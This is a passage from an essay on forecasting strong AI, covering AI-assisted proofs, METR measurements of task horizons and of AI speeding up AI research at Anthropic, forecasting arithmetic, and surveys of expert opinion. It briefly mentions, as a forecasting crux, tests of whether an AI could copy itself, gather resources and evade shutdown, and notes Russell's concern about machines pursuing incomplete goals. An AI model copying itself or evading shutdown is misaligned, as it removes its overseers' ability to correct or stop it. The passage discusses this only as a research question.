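The best evidence of what AI can do when a computer can check the answer comes from mathematics. In September an OpenAI model produced a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Williams writes that the proof "appears to have solved" the question of whether smooth flows in three dimensions always stay smooth, which is one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems.

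In November a mathematician at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, the proof was originally 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Williams reports that the result has since been independently verified, citing the Lean community's blog.

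Lean can't confirm that the final statement in such a proof really is the Riemann hypothesis. People have to do that by reading the statement and the definitions, but they don't need to read the rest of the 17.4 million lines.

Nobody can place either proof on METR's scale, because no person had ever finished the task. If the results stand, they refute the idea that AI can only recombine what people already know how to do. They also make it harder to argue that models have no judgement. Lean can reject a wrong step, but it can't identify which of many correct steps will help complete the proof, so Alpöge, Claude or both had to choose well. The strength of this evidence for Claude's judgement depends heavily on how much of the choosing Claude did.

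But bad choices also do little harm in mathematics. A model can try an approach, get a definite answer about whether each step is correct, and drop the approach if it fails. Companies can also train models on those answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress might not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check.

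AI models may struggle to make progress even with a clear score when each attempt costs money. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% of speed took them about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on that time. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were only noise. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable, though many weren't very original. This task is closer to an automated researcher's real job than a proof is, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are no longer the best models, and further gains are hard to find in a contest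 that people have already worked on for two years.

### Two readings of the same numbers

People with short timelines treat the gap between tests and real work as a delay. If the length of real tasks that AI can complete stays a fixed factor behind METR's test results, even the full factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 15 to 20 months. OpenAI's success rates on long tasks nearly doubled or more than doubled in seven months, and the proofs suggest that the upper limit of AI ability is very high. On this view, a company needs agents that do research well enough to be worth running in large numbers, and they can reach that point long before anyone would trust them with a hospital.

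People with long timelines read the same figures as evidence that test results and performance in real jobs are diverging. They care about the 80% row, since an employee who failed half of her assignments wouldn't keep her job, and they would like to see 95% as well. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that those who think AI is a normal technology prefer market indicators, while the other side listens to people in the industry. He cites Naam's article as a sign that graphs of AI capabilities, including METR's, can be misleading.

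Going from 16-minute tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour week, at 80% success, requires a little over seven doublings. That would take about two years at METR's rate, but more than eleven at the 19 months per doubling in the table. The two trend lines would look much the same for the first few months.

OpenAI could do much to settle the matter with data it already holds. It could take a few hundred requests from March 2026, time its own researchers doing them, discard those that make no sense, and give the rest to each new model. This would replace the estimated times with measured ones and keep the work from getting harder as the agents improve. If the 80% horizon on that fixed set then doubled about every four months, Naam's gap would be a delay. If it rose slowly while METR's trend line kept climbing, anyone using that line to date strong AI would have to move the forecast considerably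 later.

Work that no program can check needs a separate test. Opus 5.5 is borderline at designing evaluations, and METR can ask its staff to grade next year's models in the same way, preferably without telling them which designs came from models and which from colleagues. If the designs are clearly useful by late 2027, that would be strong evidence that skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement. If they are still borderline while models continue to improve quickly at mathematics and code, that would support the sceptics' view.

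## How the same evidence leads to different dates

Two forecasters could agree about every weakness of today's models and still predict dates for strong AI that are thirty years apart. Both might accept that models need far more examples than people do, keep little of what they learn while working, and do worse on real jobs than on tests. But to predict a date, they also have to judge how many abilities are missing, how long each will take to develop, whether researchers can work on them all at once, and how much AI will speed up the research.

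### The arithmetic of missing abilities

In an illustration with invented numbers, each missing ability takes three years of research on average, and strong AI arrives when researchers supply the last one.

If researchers have to close the gaps between current AI and strong AI one at a time, and each takes three years, then three gaps take 9 years and eight take 24. If AI doubles the pace of research from the first day, those times fall to 4.5 and 12 years.

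If separate teams can work on all the gaps at once, the wait is only as long as the slowest team takes. Suppose that the time for each gap follows an exponential distribution, so an open gap is always equally likely to close in the next month, however long people have already worked on it. With three gaps open, the first closes after 3/3 = 1 year on average. The next takes another 3/2 = 1.5 years, and the last one another 3:

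expected time = 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 5.5 years

With eight gaps the sum continues to 1/8, and the answer is about 8.2 years.

| How researchers close the gaps | Three gaps | Eight gaps |
|---|---|---|
| In turn | 9 years | 24 years |
| In turn, at double the pace | 4.5 years | 12 years |
| All at once | 5.5 years | 8.2 years |
| All at once, at double the pace | 2.8 years | 4.1 years |

The estimates range from under 3 years to 24, even though they all assume the same difficulty for a single gap. Going from three gaps to eight nearly triples the total time if researchers close them one at a time, but adds only about half if they work on all of them at once. The chance of finishing early changes even more. If the time to close each gap is random, the chance of closing all eight within ten years is about 75% when researchers work on them at once and 2% when they work on them one at a time.

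Some gaps can probably be closed in parallel, while others depend on earlier progress. Researchers can improve a model's mathematics and vision separately, but they can't do much about its learning over six months of office work until it has a way to store what it learns. The number of separate gaps is also uncertain. If Sutskever is right that models generalise badly, several weaknesses that look separate may share a cause and a fix.

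### Erdil, Barnett and Karpathy

In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, spent four hours discussing why they disagreed about when AI would raise economic growth above 5% a year. AI would do this only after companies had put it to work. Barnett's median estimate was 10 to 15 years, and Erdil's was 30 to 35.

They agreed on most of the facts. Models could solve very hard mathematics problems but got stuck in silly loops when they used a web browser. Erdil described a game in which a password is in one of ten files. Finding it pays $3, and opening a file costs $1. A player who keeps going until the password turns up opens 5.5 files and loses $2.50 on average. The sensible choice is not to play, but the models of the time played.

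Barnett pointed out that AI had mastered games, language and mathematics within about a decade. He thought that perhaps only one or two large gaps remained, chiefly agency, the ability to plan and act sensibly over long periods, and that much larger-scale reinforcement learning might close them.

Erdil replied that the computing behind those successes had grown about a billionfold, or nine orders of magnitude, and that nobody could sustain that growth. That increase had brought three abilities, or one for every three orders of magnitude. If companies managed only three more orders of magnitude by the end of the decade, they might get one more ability, and it might not be agency. He also expected the list to grow, because each problem researchers solved had revealed new ones.

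So Barnett saw few remaining gaps and a method that might close them all, while Erdil saw many gaps and slowing progress. Erdil also argued from evolution. People differ enormously at chess but hardly at all at walking or getting through an ordinary day, which suggests to him that evolution spent a very long time perfecting the everyday skills and that engineers will find them hard to copy. This argument seems weaker than his point about computing, because sight is ancient too and image recognition was one of deep learning's first successes. The password game is also outdated evidence, since the best models of late 2026 learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people.

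Erdil had moved his date for AI that can do any remote job from about 2064 to about 2055, because AI's progress in mathematics and AI companies' revenues had exceeded his expectations. Barnett reasonably asked why he had not moved it further, since a forecaster who can predict that next year's estimate will be earlier should adopt the earlier estimate now. Erdil answered that his estimate for explosive growth had been something like 200 years before he studied AI closely, and that progress in agency had not surprised him in the way mathematics had. That is a fair defence as long as he thinks the next surprise could move his estimate in either direction. His median for the full automation of remote work has since come down to 2045, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

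In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy estimated that it would take about a decade before anyone could employ agents like interns. He said they still lacked several things, including continual learning and the ability to use a computer properly. He considered each problem solvable but hard, and he based his estimate on his sense, after about fifteen years in the field, of how long such problems take. He assumed no sudden acceleration, because he expected AI to help with AI research much as compilers and search engines had helped programmers for decades. The coding agents that amazed him two months later showed that one of these gaps was closing quickly, but not that the rest would close as fast.

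### When AI speeds up AI research

In recursive self-improvement, AI does part of the work of building better AI, the better AI then does more of that work, and so on. This would disrupt the steady pace of progress that Karpathy assumed.

If researchers close the same three-year gaps one at a time, and each closed gap makes all later research 25% faster, the first gap takes 3 years, the second 2.4 and the third 1.9. Three gaps then take 7.3 years, eight take 12.5, and even an endless list would take no more than 15. With feedback that strong, Erdil's forecast could be decades too late even if he is right about every hidden gap. But if each gap is also 25% harder than the one before, the two effects cancel and eight gaps take 24 years again.

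In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) discuss a model of this contest and ask whether the feedback could sustain itself. Suppose a software improvement takes a year and doubles the research that a company's AI can do. If each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next one takes nine months, the one after takes less than seven, and progress accelerates even if people add no staff or computers. If each needs three times as much, the next takes 18 months and the one after takes 27. AI still helps in this second case, but progress slows unless people keep adding staff or computers.

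Experiments make the condition harder to meet, because they need chips and better software doesn't create any. Ryan Greenblatt models this with a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. If labour doubles and computing stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, rather than twice as fast. The loop then sustains itself only if each doubling needs less than 1.46 times as much research as the last, so it would narrowly fail in the example where each doubling needs 1.5 times as much.

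Nobody knows the true number, and modest changes to a model's assumptions can move its date by years. In a February 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa reduced the AI Futures Project's model to eight parameters. In his version, AI is doing 99% of AI research in about 2032.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the best evidence so far about the size of the feedback. Its researchers had access from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw staffing and computing figures, training records and test scores for three unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

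METR estimated that Anthropic's pace in October 2026 was roughly double (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The public part of the calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other causes had mattered a lot in late 2025. The AI mostly assisted people. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours quotes an employee who described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude" and keep whatever works.

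The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff, in informal polls, put their own speed-up from the newest internal model at around 12 times. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. A 12-fold speed-up for staff and a doubling of the company's overall pace can both be roughly right, because a company doubles its pace if AI makes a little over half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged.

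In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is speeding up.

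The result also matters to Anthropic's own rules, which draw a line at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic reported that it was still below that line. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the company's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a share-offering document that it has crossed the line.

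### How large the speed-up is, and what caused it

The public scores support several estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times | Infobae |
| Anthropic's index, with them | 1.9 times | Infobae |
| Allowing for a one-off jump from one very large training run | 1.4 times | Rodriguez |
| Comparing with other companies' models as well | 1.4 times | Lorica |
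| Range across METR's ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |

Toby Ord proposed that the jump was a one-off, because Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a sudden gain that doesn't repeat. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered that the scores were never METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. He may well be right, though nobody outside can check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a lower figure in the comparison with other companies, which could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

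The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to weaken it, but concluded that the acceleration was real. On November 28 he disputed its cause. If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to buy them more computers for testing ideas. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, but Tadepalli meant the computing used for research. Once he counted it, AI's share of the acceleration fell below half. The formula above gives a similar answer. If labour and research computing both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. AI's share is then 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

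Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano reached a similar view. They found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much AI contributed. The cause of the acceleration affects forecasts because better AI can keep producing better AI, but spending stops growing when money or chips run short. The two causes are not fully separate, though, since AI may be the reason the extra computers were worth buying.

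METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a more controlled method at the end of November. The researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

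This design avoids the problem of Anthropic catching up with its rivals, because everyone did the same task. But it was only a pilot, and the task had a machine-readable score. It also compared two AI models with each other, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. The result suggests that better models were still speeding up this sort of research, but it doesn't measure the speed-up of a whole company.

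### What a doubled pace does to a date

Suppose a forecaster thought in October 2025 that strong AI needed ten more years of work at the pace of that time. She then accepts METR's estimate completely. Her new date still depends on what she assumes next:

- If all of the work now goes twice as fast and stays that way, ten years become five.
- If only half of it is the well-specified kind that METR measured, and the two halves come in turn, that half takes 2.5 years and the rest still takes 5, or 7.5 in total.
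- If the pace keeps doubling every year, to four times and then eight times the old pace, she needs only 2.5 years.

Greenblatt's reaction was closest to the third case. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi, and he said the study greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one or two years. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found near-complete automation of its research plausible by the end of 2027. Naam's view is nearer the second case, because he thinks results on well-defined tasks are weak evidence about real work.

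METR can't settle which assumption is right. It saw no sign that a shortage of computing, data or new methods would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, so it wasn't very confident in that finding.

### Starting assumptions

People also differ in what they believed before seeing the evidence. Williams defends a "default scepticism" about claims that AI will soon transform the world. Changes on that scale are extremely rare, so anyone who predicts one within a few years needs unusually strong evidence.

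People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about when strong AI will arrive, because they started with different estimates. Suppose two people agree that the evidence of 2026 is five times as likely if strong AI arrives within five years as if it doesn't. If one started with a 2% chance of early arrival and the other with 20%, Bayes' rule raises their estimates to about 9% and 56%.

- First person: odds of 2 to 98 become 10 to 98, a chance of about 9%.
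- Second person: odds of 20 to 80 become 100 to 80, a chance of about 56%.

They have read the evidence the same way, yet one still thinks early arrival is unlikely and the other now expects it. Another finding of equal strength would move their estimates to about 34% and 86%. The two will eventually agree if such findings keep coming, but possibly not before strong AI arrives.

It is harder to say where the first number comes from. If strong AI belongs with the great transformations of history, 2% may even be generous, but 20% looks low if it belongs with the things that sceptics said computers wouldn't soon do. Default scepticism is a good reason to demand evidence, but it isn't a way to choose between these comparisons.

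Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks their best arguments prove less than many readers suppose. He separates the claim that AI will come to do most of the work of improving AI from the claim that this will happen within a few years and have enormous effects. The good sceptical arguments count only against the second claim. They give reasons to expect self-improvement to go more slowly and its effects to spread more gradually. Someone persuaded by them should therefore move her date from, say, 2029 to 2045, rather than conclude that it will never happen.

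### Eight weeks of argument

If such differences came from misunderstanding, a long conversation should reduce them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, and the 11 concerned participants were all specialists.

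They read, argued online and met on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Chance of catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

The two groups' estimates converged slightly, mostly because concerned participants lowered theirs. The arguments were not the only cause, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4. Both groups could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the remaining disagreement.

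The organisers also asked them to find cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown. In expectation, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

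The two groups disagreed much more about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The question covers political power as well as ability, so it isn't a timeline for strong AI, but its wording alone can't explain a gap of four centuries. The groups were much closer on the probability of severe harm of several kinds over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

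The groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of the many animals that died out after humans arrived. The study's twenty-two participants can't represent everyone who disagrees about AI, and it predates nearly all the evidence from 2025 and 2026. Still, it gives little reason to hope that one more benchmark result will lead the groups to agree on dates.

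### Planning for a wide range of dates

Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that most people shouldn't try to decide which forecast is right. Many well-informed people have disagreed for a long time, so a forecaster who gives a narrow range of dates has to believe, without good reason, that nearly all the others are wrong.

The forecasters who seem most committed to a date also give wide ranges. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by 2028, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

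Planners therefore can't justify choosing whichever date in the range is most convenient. Ord compares a minister who does this to a mayor who ignores a volcano because it has only a 20% chance of erupting next year. Waiting for experts to agree is no better, since they may not agree until it is too late to prepare. He recommends that governments prepare for early arrival, and that some people also start projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have any influence keeps about 80% of its expected value.

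An objection is that probability alone doesn't determine how people should divide their effort, so two people with identical timelines could make opposite plans. On Ord's numbers, late arrival is four times as likely as arrival within five years. If a year of work would do five times as much good in the early case, perhaps because so few people are prepared for it, then someone who accepts his distribution should still work mainly on the early case.

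Ord agrees that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But he suspects that people already in the field have put so much effort into preparing for strong AI to arrive early that they are close to betting on it. If so, the next person to join may do more good with a slow project, even if she thinks strong AI could come next year.

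## What practitioners mean when they say they are not worried

Ord and Kokotajlo publish whole distributions of dates. Most practitioners don't, and often all the public hears from them is that strong AI doesn't worry them. It is easy to take this for a long timeline, but people who say it can believe at least five different things:

- Strong AI is far off. David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, wrote that "the problems with AI seem so difficult that I'm not worried about these issues".
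- It may be near, but it will be harmless. The AI researcher Kevin Korb saw "every prospect of building an AI that behaves reasonably vis-a-vis humans". He was speaking only about harm, and he wasn't sure that people could build one at all.
- It could be dangerous, but others will deal with it. Plaisted expected people to be so concerned about misuse that "they will take safeguards to prevent such problems".
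- Nearer harms matter more. "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", wrote an anonymous researcher in 2024, who feared what people would do with much stupider AI.
- The question is too vague to answer. Asked for the chance of human extinction, the AGI researcher Pei Wang replied, "I don't think it makes much sense to talk about 'probability' here".

Of the five beliefs, only the belief that strong AI is far off is about timing, and Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars expresses it. Someone who holds any of the other four could expect strong AI next year.

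People can also hold several of these beliefs at once, as Plaisted did. Although he was not worried himself, he said he was surprised that other people weren't more concerned, and that awareness of the risks was probably lower than it should be.

### Kruel's interviews

Plaisted, Korb and Wang were answering Alexander Kruel, a blogger who began e-mailing experts in 2011 to find out how academics saw the risks of AI. *Kruel AI Interviews* (AI Impacts, 2014), a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, says he interviewed 37 people and probably finished in 2012. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reprints his e-mail and the last version of his questions, but dates the series to 2011–2013.

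Kruel told the experts that he was not a journalist and was conducting an informal interview for the community blog LessWrong. His final questions were, in short:

1. If no catastrophe halts progress, by what years is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans "(or better, perhaps unevenly)" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming?
2. How much harder would it then be to build something substantially better?
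3. Will AI ever overwhelmingly outperform people at academic research?
4. How likely is such an AI to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years?
5. How important is it to study the risks before building one?
6. If someone creates an AI that can modify itself and isn't provably safe, how likely is human extinction within 100 years?

Twenty of the 37 gave all three years for the first question. Their median answers were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%.

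The whole group would probably have given later dates, partly because some of the most doubtful people gave no years. Plaisted remarked only that human-level intelligence always seems to come later than people expect. Peter Bentley of University College London wished that the field were "on track to create something as clever as a frog". AI Impacts also classified ten of the 27 interviewees with the most usable predictions as AGI researchers, who presumably chose that work because they thought it could succeed. The answers weren't fully independent either. Kruel's e-mail listed the people he had already interviewed, and Bentley wrote that he agreed with one of them.

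AI Impacts found that most interviewees seemed to think human extinction implausible, but it quoted only an arbitrary selection of answers and gave no count. The computer scientist Paul Cohen put the chance "near zero", and Peter Gacs put it near 1%. Michael Dyer, an exception, was certain that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them.

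The group's median date was 2035 and most of its members were calm, which suggests that people could be calm without expecting a late date. But the calm interviewees and those who gave early dates might have been different people. Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, is better evidence because he answered both questions. He gave 2030, 2050 and 2100 as his three years, and thought such a machine had a 90% chance of becoming superhuman within five years. Yet he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at 0.01%.

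A late date can explain almost none of that. He thought AI had a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so if it were certain to arrive, the risk would still be about 0.01% / 0.9 = 0.011%, or one in 9,000. He must have thought people were very unlikely to build AI badly, or that badly built AI was very unlikely to kill everyone. He still wanted a little more work on safety immediately, and "vastly" more as AGI came closer.

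Kruel tried to separate danger from timing by asking for the chance of human extinction *given* a badly made AI, but some interviewees still considered timing in their answers. Nilsson answered for the current century, Cohen described how things looked from where he sat "today", and another interviewee wrote that "in my lifetime" machines wouldn't be able to speed up human extinction as well as people can. A low estimate in Kruel's interviews can therefore partly reflect a long timeline.

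### Rohrer, Hayes and Wang

Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories, gave 2032, 2052 and 2072 as his three years, and warned that they were guesses he couldn't defend scientifically. He put the chance of extinction below 1%. He saw no need to spend more money on the risk and worried more about new variants of existing viruses and bacteria.

He may have been calm partly because he thought there was less than a 1% chance that a human-level AI would make itself vastly superhuman, even within five years. If that is right, people would have time to notice problems and fix them. He also expected some warning, because he thought a robot that could learn from experience in complex, unstructured surroundings might appear about 20 years before human-level AI.

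Tim Finin of the University of Maryland was just as calm, though he expected strong AI much later. He gave 20, 100 and 200 years for the three probabilities and put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand. Finin's median was a century away and Rohrer's about forty years, so anyone who inferred their dates from their level of concern would have got at least one of them badly wrong.

Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, rejected the question of when human-level AI would arrive. If "human-level" meant an artificial person like HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, his answer was never. He thought building one was probably close to impossible, and that nobody needed artificial people when there were so many real ones. But he thought computers were already superhuman at some things and that self-driving cars would be far better drivers than people. His "never" therefore applies to artificial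 people and not to strong AI, which could do nearly all intellectual work without resembling a person.

Hayes's answer on extinction was "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." He imagined a superintelligent machine as an unworldly scientist who answers questions and has no wish to change anything. It would have ambitions only if somebody built them in, and as far as he knew, nobody was. Karnofsky proposed a similar machine, a powerful AI that only gives advice. Hayes's argument depends on companies continuing to build machines like that, but they now sell agents that pursue a goal for hours. Although a goal set by a user isn't quite an ambition, zero is much harder to defend now than when Hayes said it.

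Wang said that one could talk about the "probability" of extinction only by dropping all of the word's mathematical meaning. His reply is easy to misread as reassurance, but he didn't give a low number, so he belongs with neither the people who called extinction implausible nor those who feared it.

Other experts refused to be interviewed or to let Kruel publish their names. One admired the practice of asking for probabilities but didn't feel well enough informed to give any in public, though he said he might be more forthcoming "in private in a bar". Another declined to discuss timing but still expressed a view on it, calling speculation about AI a waste of time because the field was at an impasse and needed someone like Newton or Einstein.

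### What "human-level" meant

In his early interviews, Kruel asked about "roughly human-level machine intelligence", and several experts objected to the phrase. Hayes complained that it implied intelligence could be measured on one simple scale, like sea level. Bentley wrote that in one sense all life on Earth has human-level intelligence, since every species has been evolving for the same length of time and copes well with its own problems.

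Nilsson replaced the phrase with a test: the point at which AI can do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. This is much clearer, though he didn't say whether to count kinds of job or numbers of workers. If most people work in a few common jobs, AI could do the work of 80% of workers long before it could do 80% of the kinds of job.

A reader of the blog proposed asking about programming, engineering and research, and Kruel later used something similar. The new wording ruled out Hayes's artificial person, but it also changed what people were predicting. A machine could be as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming and still be unable to run a law firm. It could even be weak at one of the four, since Kruel allowed its abilities to be uneven. The medians therefore combine answers to slightly different questions, and the later one was about something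 somewhat less than strong AI.

### When people think worry should begin

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers, mostly about dates. They also asked how far people's concerns about AI came from misunderstandings of the research. Most of the 118 researchers who answered thought that misunderstandings played a large part, and 74 described the most important ones. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) sorts these answers into categories, and one answer could fall into several:

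| What researchers thought people got wrong | Answers, of 74 |
|---|---|
| They underestimate how far away AGI is at the present rate | 13 |
| They think AI will control people or fight them | 11 |
| They overestimate the state of the art in other ways | 10 |
| They underestimate how far AI is from general, open-ended tasks | 9 |
| They are too influenced by fiction | 7 |
| They overestimate how far away strong AI is | 2 |

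Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, treats the complaints about the state of the art, open-ended tasks and the distance to AGI as one view. As she reconstructs it, the impressive demonstrations are a large share of everything AI can do, and AI often fails on slight variations of them and needs problems to be very well specified. On this view, building a machine that could live successfully in the world even as a rat would be wildly ambitious, so human-level AI must be unimaginably far away. Grace herself was concerned about AI risk, but she deferred to the researchers on the technology and concluded that general AI was probably further off than she had thought.

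She also suspected that they had misjudged why she disagreed with them. She had the impression that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, so when they meet a worried person, they conclude that this person expects dangerous AI very soon.

Suppose an engineer and a campaigner both expect strong AI in 2060. The engineer thinks people should start to worry ten years ahead. The campaigner thinks preparing will take forty-five years, so she is already worried in 2017. The engineer applies his own rule to her, concludes that she must expect strong AI by 2027, and tells her that she has misunderstood the technology. But they disagree only about how long it takes to prepare.

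Grace called this a weak impression and had no data on how often it happens, but it fits what Hector Levesque, another AI researcher, told Kruel. Levesque said awareness of the risks was low because the technology was well behind past predictions, "and so concern for risks is correspondingly low".

Practitioners who think other people worry about AI for bad reasons may still think there is something to worry about. The 2016 survey also described a problem raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a machine pursuing an incomplete goal may do great damage to whatever the goal leaves out. AI Impacts reports that two thirds of researchers called this problem at least moderately important. Nearly half wanted more safety research, while 11% thought it already had too much priority.

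### Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers at much greater length. According to Gates's *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 were picked at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five were recommended. Of the 97, 38 were PhD students. This is a better sample of ordinary researchers than Kruel's.

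Gates asked participants what excited and worried them about AI, then described systems that might be able to replace all current human jobs, such as an AI chief executive or an AI scientist, and asked, "do you think this will ever happen, and if so when?" Before this question, Gates described ten years of rapid progress and growing investment, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

At some point in the conversation, 75% of participants said that strong AI would happen. Some named several periods, so the project also put each person in a single group. It put people who gave a very wide range in a separate group and grouped everyone else by the earliest date they gave.

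| When AGI would come | Researchers, of 97 |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 19 |
| In 50 to 200 years | 24 |
| After more than 200 years | 9 |
| Very wide range | 20 |
| Never | 21 |
| No answer on timing | 4 |

The people who said "never" mostly explained that they couldn't see current progress leading to AGI. They were answering in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and some may have changed their minds since.

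Gates then asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The researchers were split, and their reasons for rejecting the argument included several beliefs that lead practitioners to say they are not worried. Some thought such problems would be solved in the normal course of development, or that testing would catch them before release. Others replied that people are badly aligned with each other too, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. In further discussion, 17 people said that misuse was the bigger problem, and 11 said that humanity faced more dangerous large-scale risks.

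Researchers who expected AGI were somewhat more likely to accept the argument, but many of those who rejected it also expected AGI. Agreement also didn't fall steadily as expected dates got later. Researchers who expected AGI in 50 to 200 years accepted the argument less often than those who expected it in more than 200 years, though these groups had only 24 and 9 people, so the difference may well be due to chance.

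Many of the opinions people gave in these interviews were also unsettled. Nine people said at one point that AGI would happen and at another that it wouldn't. Of the 95 who responded to the argument about designers' intentions, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Five or six months later, about half of those asked said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Some researchers who aren't worried may not have thought much about the risks.

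Gates attached caveats to the results. Not every participant was asked every question, partly because some questions were added later and Gates skipped some that seemed unlikely to interest a particular person. One assistant sorted most of the answers into categories, somewhat haphazardly, and Gates didn't check all of the sorting.

The caveat matters most for the question of whether participants would work on AI alignment. Gates asked it less often when someone thought that AGI would never come or that the arguments were wrong, to avoid annoying them. Of the 55 people with an answer, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. If none of the 42 people without an answer would have been interested, the share among all 97 participants would be 13%.

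### Why 3% is not a count of the worried

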